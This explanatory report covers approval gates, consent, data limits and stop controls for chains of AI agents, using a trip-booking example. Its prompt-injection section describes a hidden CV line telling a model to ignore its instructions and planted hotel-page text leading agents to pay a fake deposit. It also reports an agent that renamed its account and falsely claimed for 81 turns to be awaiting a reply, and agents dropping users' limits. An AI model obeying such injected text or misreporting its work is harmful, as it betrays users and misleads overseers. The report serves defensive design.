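# Where human approval, consent, data limits and emergency stops belong when several AI agents act for a user

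## How a chain of AI agents carries out a task for a user

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as searching, paying or sending messages, over several steps. Someone planning a trip can give the whole job to one agent, or to a group in which one agent looks for flights, another finds a hotel, and another pays. Travel companies already offer agents that make bookings. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes one that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants.

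When several AI agents act for one person, four controls govern their work. Human approval determines which steps wait for that person, consent defines what the person has permitted, data limits determine what information each agent receives, and emergency stops halt work that has already begun. These controls act at different places in the chain, so this section explains how the chain works.

### Agents, tools and handoffs

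A language model on its own only produces text. A tool is software the model can call to do something in the world, such as query a fare database or charge a card. An agent works in a loop in which the model reads the task, picks a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds that one agent can serve as a tool for another.

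In a handoff, one agent passes a task, data or authority to another. The handoff is often a message in ordinary language, and the receiving agent has little information about the job beyond that message and any records the two agents share. If the message leaves out a price limit the user set, the next agent has no limit to follow.

IMDA describes three simple ways to arrange a group of agents. In a sequential arrangement, the agents work one after another, each using the previous one's output as its input, as when a hotel agent receives the arrival time from a flight agent. In a supervised arrangement, a coordinating agent receives the user's request, splits it up and assigns the parts to sub-agents. In a sample program from Microsoft (2025), for example, an agent named TravelManager calls one agent for exchange rates and another for activities, then assembles the plan. In a swarm, the agents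 work at the same time and hand tasks to each other as needed.

No arrangement is right for every job, and real systems mix them. A sequence suits a procedure with known steps, while a swarm may be better for open-ended research. A coordinating agent is an obvious place for the designer to put a check, because requests and results pass through it, whereas in a swarm the designer has to put checks around each agent or each tool.

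### The example trip

In the example used from here on, a user asks for a flight, a hotel and a rental car for one trip, and a coordinating agent directs five sub-agents.

| Sub-agent | Its part of the task | Price | Cancellation terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight agent | Finds and books the flight | €600 | Non-refundable |
| Hotel agent | Finds and books the hotel | €450 | Free until 48 hours before arrival |
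| Car agent | Finds and books the car | €120 | €25 fee |
| Payment agent | Pays for the bookings | – | – |
| Calendar agent | Enters the trip in the user's calendar | – | – |

The coordinating agent reads the user's request, sends the dates and preferences to the flight, hotel and car agents, and compares the results. The payment agent pays for the three bookings, which cost €1,170 together. The calendar agent records the dates, and the coordinating agent reports back to the user.

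How much harm any of these agents can cause depends on two things that people often confuse. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, how freely it decides what to do towards its goal. The payment agent may have almost no autonomy, since it pays the bills it receives, but it can spend the user's money. A research agent that reads hotel reviews and chooses which leads to follow can't book anything, even though it has a great deal of autonomy.

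Different measures limit an agent's action-space and its autonomy. Removing a tool, or cutting a calendar permission from "read and write" to "read", reduces the action-space. Detailed instructions and human involvement reduce autonomy. In IMDA's scheme, human involvement ranges from reviewing every action to only observing. Action-space is hardest to specify for agents that operate an ordinary computer and browser, because they can do nearly anything a person could do on that computer.

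### The four controls

At an approval gate, the workflow waits until a person accepts, changes or rejects a proposed step. For example, the user sees the €600 fare and its terms, and the flight agent doesn't book until the user agrees. Gates suit steps that are costly or hard to reverse, but they take up the user's time.

Consent is the user's prior permission for a kind of action or a use of data. For example, a user who says "Book me a hotel near the conference centre, within this budget" consents to many possible bookings without having seen any of the hotels. A mandate is a checkable record of that permission, with limits such as price, purpose and expiry.

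Data limits put data minimisation into practice by giving each agent and service only the personal data its part of the task requires. The car agent, for example, needs confirmation that the user holds a driving licence but does not need the rest of the user's calendar.

An emergency stop halts a running agent or a whole chain of them. Suppose the flight agent has booked and the user then notices that the dates are wrong. The stop has to reach the hotel, car and payment agents before they act on the same dates, and it doesn't recover the €600 already spent.

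Approval covers one step, and consent covers a range of steps. Data limits restrict what the agents know, and an emergency stop halts what is already running. Having one of these controls doesn't remove the need for the others. Approving a fare doesn't settle who may see the user's passport number. Consent with a price limit won't halt a hotel agent that is booking the wrong week at a permitted price. Strict data limits don't prevent the payment agent from paying twice.

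### Why a chain is harder to govern than a single agent

Errors pass from one agent to the next. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Where they could measure its position, the original error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often chains fail. The runs also involved no people, so the study doesn't show whether a human at the right point would have noticed the error.

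The errors an observer sees are often caused by earlier ones. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) separated new mistakes from the consequences of earlier ones. Mistaken actions were the largest group, and only 35% of them were new mistakes. A check at the payment step may therefore come several steps after the trip went wrong.

Agents also misread each other or pass on the task in altered form. In ten of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the team worked on the wrong question from the start. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations. When agents delegated work, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened the user's limits,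 including price ceilings and approval gates. A control that exists only as a sentence in the first agent's instructions can therefore disappear at a handoff. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source.

A team of agents can fail even when each agent does its part correctly. Suppose the user's flight leaves on the evening of the 12th and lands on the 13th. The hotel agent has been told only that the user travels on the 12th, so it books a room from that night, and the user pays for a night they spend on the plane. *Global Coherence* (2026) studies such cases. In its experiments, varying how the models reasoned did not remove the failures, but supplying the missing information did. In the hotel example, including the arrival time in the handoff would presumably help more than using a more capable agent.

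Agents that cooperate pass each other notes, memory and half-finished results, and this can expose personal data to agents that don't need it.

Outside companies may run some of the agents, and they set their own terms. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reported in November that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. A user's consent does not oblige an airline to deal with the user's agent. If the hotel chain runs the hotel agent, the company running the coordinating agent probably can't inspect how the hotel agent works. IMDA warns that this makes the possible outcomes harder to test and anticipate.

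### How small error rates add up

Suppose the trip takes ten steps: reading the request, three searches, three reservations, the payment, the calendar entry and the final report. Suppose too that each step comes out right 98% of the time, regardless of what happens at the others. The chance that all ten come out right is

0.98 × 0.98 × … × 0.98 = 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

So about 18% of trips would contain at least one error, although no single step looks unreliable.

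The 82% figure assumes that the steps fail independently, which need not be true. If the coordinating agent misreads the date at the start, the flight, hotel and car searches are likely to go wrong together. When failures cluster like this, they fall in fewer trips, so more trips have no errors. If every step is right 98% of the time, the share of trips without errors must lie between 80%, when no two failures fall in the same trip, and 98%, when all the failures fall in the same 2% of trips. The 82% figure is near the bottom of that range.

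The 98% may not hold in a long job, because a developer who tests steps one at a time, with correct inputs, learns little about how an agent performs halfway through. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would succeed on about 33% of tasks roughly four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The proposed explanation is that an agent that has made a wrong decision tends to persist in it. Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case from a simulated company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

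Other results point the opposite way. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected subtasks. If success on each subtask were independent of the others, the models' scores on separate subtasks would imply a 41.4% success rate on the longest chains. The actual rate was 74.4%. Part of that gap comes from the grading, which checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model able to handle the early parts of a job tends to handle the later ones. Each model worked alone, so the test does not include errors at handoffs between agents.

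The 82% is best treated as a baseline, not a forecast for any real trip. It leaves out repair entirely. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of repair with a simple model in which an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently at each step. If errors are never repaired, about one run in ten gets through 100 steps without failing permanently. With a 25% chance of repair at each step, about six in ten do. The parameters are invented, but the model shows why a check that catches mistakes early can help more than a slightly more accurate agent.

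### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or tool result that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Unlike the honest mistakes described so far, it can be planted by an attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter never sees the line, but the model reads it with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

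Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text, predicts what comes next, and has no built-in way to reliably separate instructions from information. SQL injection, the older attack in the article's title, inserts commands into a database through an input such as a web form, and programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data strictly apart. Language models have no equivalent separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. Filtering for suspicious phrases doesn't fully prevent it, because an attacker can always reword the request.

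In the example trip, a hotel listing could contain hidden text saying that the hotel now requires a deposit to a particular account. The hotel agent reads the page and includes the deposit in its report. When the request reaches the payment agent, it looks like an ordinary message from the coordinating agent, and nothing in it shows that the demand for a deposit came from a stranger. An attacker can therefore influence the payment agent without having access to it, by placing text on a page that another agent in the chain will read.

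David C recommends using ordinary software rules, which don't depend on the model's judgement, to limit what a deceived model can do. One such rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that has just read a hotel listing would then have no right to move the user's money, because the stranger who wrote the listing has no such right.

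## Deciding which steps need a person

Restricting an agent's permissions prevents some dangerous actions. But the flight agent must be able to book flights, and a wrong booking costs the user €600. For each step an agent can still take, someone must decide in advance whether it goes ahead or waits at an approval gate. A user who had to approve every search and every message between agents would save little time over booking the trip themselves, so the designer needs a way to rate the steps and turn the ratings into decisions.

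### Rating a step

IMDA lists severity and reversibility, which are easy to confuse, as separate factors in the impact of a mistake. Severity depends on how much error the task tolerates (a payment tolerates less than a meeting summary), whether the agent handles sensitive data, and whether it can change records or only read them. Reversibility depends on what the action sets off. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse when it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The flight agent's booking is a contract with an airline, so it may be harder to undo than a calendar entry, which the calendar agent can correct in a second.

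Some schemes combine cost and reversibility in one score. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 for harm done by a coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible, scores 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking the company's entire source code scores 10. A single number is convenient, but it doesn't show whether a step is expensive but reversible, like the €450 hotel booking, or cheap but permanent, like a €3 bus ticket. Anthropic also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which is worth copying because a user who names a flight number has already made most of the decision, while one who asks for "something in the morning" has left it to the agent.

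The likelihood of error rises with the agent's freedom to plan its own work, the complexity of the task and the number of agents that interact. IMDA adds another factor, exposure to outside systems, which opens an agent to prompt injection. That exposure can reach the payment agent through other agents' messages, as with the fake hotel deposit. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through the system. A designer who uses it would rate the payment step as exposed.

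The choice also depends on whether a person could realistically review the step. The user can check the date, price and name on a flight booking in a few seconds. Nobody will check each of 200 hotel listings as the hotel agent reads them, however risky the listings are, so requiring approval there would not provide a real check. Narrowing the agent's permissions suits such steps better.

### Singapore's four conditions for approval

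Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, from May 2026, gives four conditions under which an action should wait for a person:

- The action is high-stakes. Examples are editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, and doing something that may create legal liability.
- The action is irreversible, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
- The behaviour is atypical. The agent might open a database outside its work, or choose a delivery route twice as long as the median.
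- The user has asked to approve actions of this kind, for example purchases above a certain amount.

The framework is voluntary and complements existing law, according to The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents*. It may change. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported in October that the government is reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents.

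In the example trip, the flight meets the second condition. The hotel and car payments also meet it because IMDA counts payments as irreversible, even though the user could still cancel the hotel for free. A hotel that costs three times as much as its neighbours would meet the third condition. A user who sets a threshold of €200 would see approval requests for the flight and the hotel but not the car.

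The condition on atypical behaviour differs from the others because the designer can't list such actions beforehand. Software has to recognise them while the agent runs, which requires some record of what is normal. In IMDA's case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, a developer may have given standing permission for a command that fetches documentation. If a later command looks similar but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval.

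*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a comparable checklist of reversibility, scope, cost, novelty and the agent's confidence that it has understood the user. It is stricter in holding that irreversible actions, including purchases, always warrant approval. Taken literally, this rule requires approval for a €3 bus ticket as well as a €600 flight. Nobody has to estimate anything under a flat rule, but trivial requests use up the user's attention. Singapore's advice to consumers leaves more to judgement. According to AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026), it tells people to require approval for "significant actions" and to grant it once rather than choose "always allow".

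People may well disagree about what is significant. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-focused reviewer, and judge 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The actions were mostly hard cases and the reviewers were simulated, so the figure doesn't measure how much real people differ. It does suggest why IMDA lets users set some of the boundaries themselves.

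### Three tiers at Dayos

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, applied such ratings to its own IT requests. Before an agent handled any of them, the company scored every type of request on how bad an agent's mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. IMDA reports the resulting tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Who acts |
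|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent proposes, and the employee who asked confirms or objects |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to accounts and to links between systems | The agent diagnoses and proposes, and an engineer must sign off |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | People only |

Only requests in the middle tier need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The agent may not handle the riskiest requests at all. The safest go ahead without approval and are audited biweekly, since an engineer can still correct a mistake afterwards. A designer could sort the steps of the trip the same way. The agents could add the calendar entry on their own, would need the user's approval to book the flight, and would have no way to take out a loan to pay for the trip.

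The case study gives no error rates or cut-off scores, so we can't tell whether Dayos divided its requests correctly. The company saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by retiring its old ticketing system, so that saving isn't evidence that the division was right. The 60%, 30% and 10% shares describe one company's requests, and a travel service's would be different.

### Horvitz's rule for acting or asking

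Ratings don't settle how to weigh a severe but unlikely mistake against a mild but frequent one. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss, so the two can be compared. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) applied this idea to deciding when software should interrupt someone. It described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

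Write P for the probability that the user wants the service. Horvitz assigned a value, or utility, to each of four outcomes, according to whether the program acts and whether the user wanted it to. The expected utility of acting is

P × u(act, wanted) + (1 − P) × u(act, unwanted)

and the expected utility of doing nothing has the same form, with the utilities for not acting. The two are equal at one value of P, and above that threshold the program should act.

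Besides acting or doing nothing, a program can ask the user. Asking is usually worse than immediately doing what the user wants, but better than doing something the user doesn't want. This typically produces two thresholds for how sure the program is that the user wants the action. It does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone deep in other work, so the program should be surer before opening one. LookOut let users set the utilities or, more simply, the two thresholds.

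Horvitz considered uncertainty about the user's goal, which the user knows well. But a user asked to approve a flight may click "approve" without noticing that the booking is for the wrong month. A rule for deciding which steps need approval therefore has to account for reviewers' mistakes.

### An expected-cost rule for approval gates

Six quantities enter the calculation:

- p is the chance that the proposed step is wrong.
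- L is the loss if a wrong step goes ahead.
- q is the share of wrong steps that the reviewer catches.
- c is the cost of asking.
- r is the share of correct steps that the reviewer wrongly rejects.
- V is the value lost by each wrongful rejection.

Without a gate, the expected loss is p·L. With a gate, the user always pays c. Some wrong steps still get through, which costs p·(1 − q)·L on average, and the reviewer turns away some good ones, which costs (1 − p)·r·V. The gate is worthwhile if it lowers the total:

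p·L > c + p·(1 − q)·L + (1 − p)·r·V

Subtracting p·(1 − q)·L from both sides leaves the rule:

**Ask when p·q·L > c + (1 − p)·r·V**

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. The rule assumes that an error causes no further loss once it is caught, so c should include any expense of redoing the work.

Each earlier rating affects the formula. Severity and reversibility determine L, the loss that remains after any cancellation or refund, so a wrong car booking that the user notices in time costs €25 instead of €120. The agent's freedom, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside content raise p. The feasibility of review affects both q and c.

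The cost of asking, c, includes the time spent waiting for an answer as well as the time the person spends reading. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this cost as a fee for the answer plus a charge for every period the task waits. If the person is available in a given period with probability a, the expected wait is 1/a periods. c is therefore larger when a fare may rise while the user is asleep. The model also includes a lower-cost alternative to asking, which is to search a little longer. For example, a flight agent unsure about the baggage allowance can look it up before asking anyone.

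### The flight and the calendar entry

Suppose that 3% of the flight agent's proposed bookings are wrong and that a wrong one loses the whole €600. Asking costs the user €1 worth of time. The user wrongly rejects 5% of good bookings, and each such rejection loses €20, perhaps because the fare has gone up by the next attempt. These figures are invented. The cost of the gate is then

€1 + 0.97 × 0.05 × €20 = €1.97

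If an attentive reviewer catches 70% of errors (another invented figure), the gate prevents an expected loss of 0.03 × 0.70 × €600 = €12.60 and is clearly worth having. But when Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into the approval requests of 1,053 paid software testers, only 13.6% of them caught it. At that rate, the expected loss prevented on the flight falls to €2.45, and the gate saves the user a net 48 cents per booking.

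For the calendar entry, we keep the 3% and assume that a mistake costs €5 and a wrongful rejection costs nothing. The last assumption favours the gate.

| Step | Benefit if the reviewer catches 70% | Benefit at 13.6% | Cost of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, L = €600 | €12.60 | €2.45 | €1.97 |
| Calendar entry, L = €5 | €0.11 | €0.02 | €1.00 |

The calendar gate wastes money because even a perfect reviewer would save only 15 cents at a cost of one euro. If the reviewer caught 70% of errors, the calendar agent would have to be wrong about 29% of the time for the gate to pay for itself, and the user should probably stop using an agent with that error rate.

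The flight gate can also cost more than it saves if the reviewer misses too many errors. It breaks even at a catch rate of €1.97 ÷ €18, or about 11%. In Anthropic's test, reviewers' catch rate for dangerous commands in a coding session fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. At that rate, the flight gate would cost €1.97 and prevent 90 cents of loss. The test doesn't predict how often travellers would catch a wrong date on a ticket, but the calculation shows that the same gate on the same step can save or lose money depending on who reviews it and what state they are in.

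Removing the gate in that situation still leaves an expected loss of €18 per booking. The designer could instead show the date and price more clearly, which raises q; have the agent choose a refundable fare, which lowers L; or have ordinary software compare the date with the user's request, which lowers p.

### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows the error rate p, but the designer often needs to know only whether it is above or below the break-even point. With the flight figures, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors is worth asking when more than about 0.5% of bookings are wrong, and one who catches 13.6% is worth asking when more than about 2.4% are. If p is somewhere between 1% and 10%, the reviewer who catches 70% is worth asking whatever the exact value.

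*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, but showing that an agent's error rate is below the threshold takes a lot of evidence. Being 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of bookings are wrong would require about 600 bookings in a row without an error. Few travellers will ever make that many, so the evidence would have to come from all of a provider's customers, and a new version of the model could make it out of date. IMDA suggests denying by default any action that has no established approval policy.

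Prompt injection is worse because its success rate isn't stable, unlike the rate of typing errors. The attacker chooses when to attack and can make the wrong step look right, which raises p and lowers q at the same time.

The answer also depends heavily on how bad the designer assumes each kind of error to be. Turan treated letting a forbidden action through as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. On that set of hard cases, the policy with the lowest loss for an automated guard was to send almost everything to a person. Turan acknowledges that a smaller ratio would have given a different policy. Expected cost also ignores how much a person can afford to lose. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing €50,000 counts as only €5, which a large company can accept, but a traveller whose savings are €50,000 has good reason to want the agent to ask anyway.

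Gates also affect one another. The rule takes q as fixed, but a reviewer who has just answered 40 requests may be less reliable. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the guard sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. Turan assumed the shape of the decline, so the percentages mean little outside the model. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a gate on the calendar entry could cost more than a euro, because it also makes the flight gate a little less effective.

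#### Losses that fall on other people

The €5 loss for the calendar entry assumes that only the user relies on it. If ten colleagues also rely on it and each loses €5, L rises to €55. The benefit of asking at a 70% catch rate is then €1.16, just above the cost. A designer who counts only the user's losses would miss that the same step now justifies asking.

Asking the user for approval sometimes doesn't help, because the harm falls on other people. Suppose the hotel agent reserves rooms at three hotels with free cancellation and cancels two on the last permitted day. The user loses nothing and would approve, but two hotels have held rooms they might have sold. Limiting the number of reservations would protect the hotels better than requiring approval. Effects on other people also come up in Singapore's consumer advice, where, according to AsiaOne, users are advised to consider whether friends,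 family and colleagues would be comfortable with an agent accessing their information.

#### Rights that should not have a price

A hotel agent could tell the hotel about a user's disability to get a suitable room. A designer could assign a monetary loss, L, to an unwanted disclosure. If L is €1,000 and the chance that the disclosure is unwanted is 0.1%, a reviewer who catches 70% of unwanted disclosures prevents an expected loss of 70 cents, so the agent would disclose without asking. The designer could raise L until the result is that the agent asks, but the designer would then have already decided that it should ask, and the calculation would add nothing.

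It is more honest to settle such steps before any calculation, by requiring the person's decision or barring the agent from acting. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, does something like this. Its agents score and rank job applicants, but recruiters and hiring managers decide on shortlisting and final selection. The expected-cost rule then applies only to steps where money and time are at stake.

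#### Steps that are harmful only together

Checking each step separately can miss harm that builds up across steps. Suppose the agents add ten upgrades to the trip at €15 each. Using the other figures from the flight example, asking about one upgrade prevents only 32 cents of expected loss, which isn't enough to justify the question, but asking once about all ten prevents €3.15, which is enough. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also warns in an addendum, as summarised in Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, that attackers can lead an agent through a series of seemingly legitimate actions that together leak protected information.

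One remedy is to monitor the whole chain as well as each step. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that the coordinating component call for human review when it detects unusual behaviour or accumulating cost across the workflow. In the example trip, the coordinating agent could keep a running total and ask the user for approval when the extras pass €50. No sub-agent could do this alone, because each has information only about its own purchases.

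L also needs correcting when an error spreads to later steps. Reading the user's dates spends no money, but if the coordinating agent reads May as June, the flight, hotel and car agents all book the wrong month. Even if the user notices soon enough to cancel the hotel and the car, the mistake costs €600 for the flight and €25 for the car. L for reading the dates is therefore €625, and at the earlier figures, a question such as "3 to 6 May?" prevents about €13 of expected loss. Once the user has confirmed the dates, the flight gate has fewer errors to catch, so it prevents less loss.

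### How often workflows put a person before an action

Public workflows rarely place a person between a model's output and an external action, such as sending an email. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates from n8n, a platform for building automated workflows by connecting blocks for apps and AI models. Only 167 of them (2.78%) placed a person there. In 41.80%, the output reached the action through software logic alone, such as a format check or a branch, and in 26.52% it went straight there. Most of the remaining templates had no detectable path from a model to an external action. Among the 4,268 templates with such a path, 3.9% had a person before the action.

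To get these figures, Tang and colleagues followed the connections for up to six steps from each AI model in the design file. They counted a human control only on strong evidence, such as an approval block or the phrase "wait for approval", because a word like "review" may describe the task itself. This rule could miss some real gates. They also counted a workflow as human-gated even if only one of its paths included a person, which raises the count. The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and found that the program had traced the paths correctly, but at a rate of 2.78%, a typical sample of that size would contain only five or six human gates.

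The files also don't record what happens when a workflow runs, so they can't show whether anyone reads the approval requests. Nor do they show whether a company that copied a template added its own approval step. Many public templates are tutorials and demonstrations, and companies keep many of their working systems private. A person can also have control without an approval block. For example, a workflow can save its reply as a Gmail draft for a person to send.

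A low share also doesn't prove that people are missing where they should be. Many of these workflows may take actions more like the calendar entry than the flight, and the study did not rate actions by severity or reversibility. One template that Tang and colleagues describe in detail asks a person only about ambiguous cases. It extracts the amounts from invoices, and ordinary code repairs the format, removes duplicates and compares each invoice with a database. A person then marks each ambiguous invoice as paid or unpaid, or archives it. The checks look for malformed, duplicate and inconsistent data, so a wrong amount in the right format could still reach the database without anyone seeing it.

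## Ordering the steps by what can be undone

In the example trip, the hotel and the car are cheap to cancel, but the flight is non-refundable. If one supplier has nothing available, the user's loss depends on what the agents have already booked elsewhere. A good booking order limits that loss without taking up the user's time, and shows where to put the approval gate.

### Why the trip can't be one transaction

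A database can treat several changes as a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does. If something fails halfway, the database restores the old values, which it can do because it controls all the data. The coordinating agent can't do this, because the airline, the hotel and the car rental firm each keep their own records.

Separate databases can act together through a procedure called two-phase commit. A coordinator asks each database to prepare the change and guarantee that it can complete it, and gives the final order only when all have done so. Every participant has to support the procedure, and *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary web services and mail servers don't, and that software on the agent's side can't make up for this. An agent that has to take irreversible actions at two companies must therefore take one first, and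 the second can fail after the first has gone through.

### Sagas

In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser arrangement for long jobs, the saga. A saga splits the job into steps that take effect one at a time and pairs each step with a compensation, a later action that offsets it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. For the trip, a saga could look like this:

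1. The hotel agent reserves the room. The compensation is to cancel it, which is free.
2. The car agent reserves the car. The compensation is to cancel it, which costs €25.
3. The flight agent buys the ticket, which has no compensation.

If the flight agent can't get the ticket, the car agent cancels the car and then the hotel agent cancels the room. Reversing the order matters when a later booking depends on an earlier one. If the hotel agent also reserved a parking space under the room booking, it should cancel the space before the room.

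*AtomicFaaS* (Heisterberg, Schirmer and Koch, 2026) lists three ways in which compensation is weaker than a database's rollback. Others can see the effect until the compensation runs, so the hotel may turn away another guest. Some effects, such as a sent email, have no compensation. Compensation also restores the original state only roughly, since the user again has no car booked but is €25 poorer.

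### Try-confirm-cancel

Try-confirm-cancel delays booking until every supplier has agreed. The coordinating agent first asks each supplier to hold what the user wants for a limited time. If all agree, it confirms the holds. If one refuses, it cancels the other holds or lets them expire, and the user pays nothing if the holds are free.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes a similar distinction, rating placing a hold as partially reversible and moving funds as irreversible. When a merchant reserves an amount on the user's card and collects it later, the collection is the commit point, after which the agent can no longer withdraw the action by itself.

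The method works only if the suppliers offer holds. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) propose that services accept tentative requests that take effect only on confirmation, because most services were designed for people, who make fewer and more deliberate requests than agents do. Even with holds, the agent confirms them one at a time, so the airline's hold could expire just after the hotel has confirmed.

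The hotel booking, with its free cancellation, works much like a hold, except that if everyone forgets about it, the user eventually has to pay, whereas a forgotten hold lapses.

### Compensable, partly compensable and final steps

We can sort the steps of the trip into three classes.

| Step | Class | Loss if undone |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the hotel | Compensable until 48 hours before arrival, then final | €0, later €450 |
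| Enter the trip in the calendar | Compensable | €0 |
| Reserve the car | Partly compensable | €25 |
| Buy the flight | Final | €600 |
| Email the itinerary to a colleague | Final | Depends on the content |

How far a booking can be undone depends on the supplier's terms and the date, so a designer can't assign one class to all hotels or all flights. Mohammadi and colleagues give a similar holiday example, with a refundable flight and a hotel that charges a cancellation fee. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if a compensation exists but costs too much. By that standard, a €600 ticket with a €590 cancellation fee is irreversible.

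Fewer actions can be completely undone than can be cancelled. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the right to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A private calendar entry can meet all three, but the hotel reservation can't because the hotel has acted on it. Undoing can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased what someone else had written since. If the calendar agent restored yesterday's calendar, it could delete a dinner the user had added today, so it should remove only the entry it made.

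Labels from a tool's maker or a public list are only a starting point. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 agent tools, classing 333 as only reading data and 115 as hardest to undo. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, 75 of his ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Part of the disagreement was about who might have observed the change and who could reverse it, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

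### The trip in two orders

Suppose the agents buy the flight first, and there is then a 5% chance that no suitable hotel is available and the user has to give up the trip. The car agent hasn't booked yet, so the expected loss is

0.05 × €600 = €30

Now suppose they reserve the hotel and the car first, and there is a 5% chance that the flight fails. The agents cancel both reservations, and the expected loss is

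0.05 × (€0 + €25) = €1.25

The 5% is invented, but the ratio between the two results doesn't depend on it. If each of the three bookings independently has a 5% chance of failing, and the trip is pointless without all three, the expected loss is about €56 for the order flight, hotel, car, compared with €1.13 for hotel, car, flight. The loss is smaller if the user can save the trip. If there is a 5% chance that the user has to switch to a hotel costing €80 more, buying the flight first costs an expected €4, still more than the €1.25 for booking the hotel first.

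The cheapest step to undo doesn't always belong first, because a step that is likely to fail should come early too. Take two neighbouring steps, A and B, with cancellation costs c and chances of failure f. If A goes first, the user loses A's cancellation cost when A succeeds and B then fails. The reverse holds if B goes first, and every other loss is the same either way. So A should go first when

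c(A) × (1 − f(A)) × f(B) < c(B) × (1 − f(B)) × f(A)

If the car booking has a 5% chance of failing, the agent should book the flight first only if the flight booking has more than about a 56% chance of failing. In that case, the agent would do better to look for another flight.

The hotel agent needs the flight's arrival time to book the right nights. Searching for a flight and buying it are separate steps, so the flight agent can search first, pass on the times and buy last.

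### Where the approval gate goes

The main approval gate belongs just before the first step that can't be undone, in this case buying the flight. By then the room and car are reserved and the fare is known, so the user can judge the whole trip and still refuse it at a cost of €25. Before then, parts of the trip might still change, and after the purchase the money is already spent. The quick question about dates from the previous section is still worth asking at the start.

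If the user often rejects trips, say one in five, the €25 charge for cancelling the car would cost an average of €5 per proposed trip. To avoid this, the agents could show the car's price when they ask for approval and reserve it after the user approves, immediately before buying the flight, but the car may be gone by then.

The approval point also has to move when a step's reversibility changes. If the user books the day before travelling, the hotel's free cancellation period has already ended, so approval has to come before both the hotel and flight bookings.

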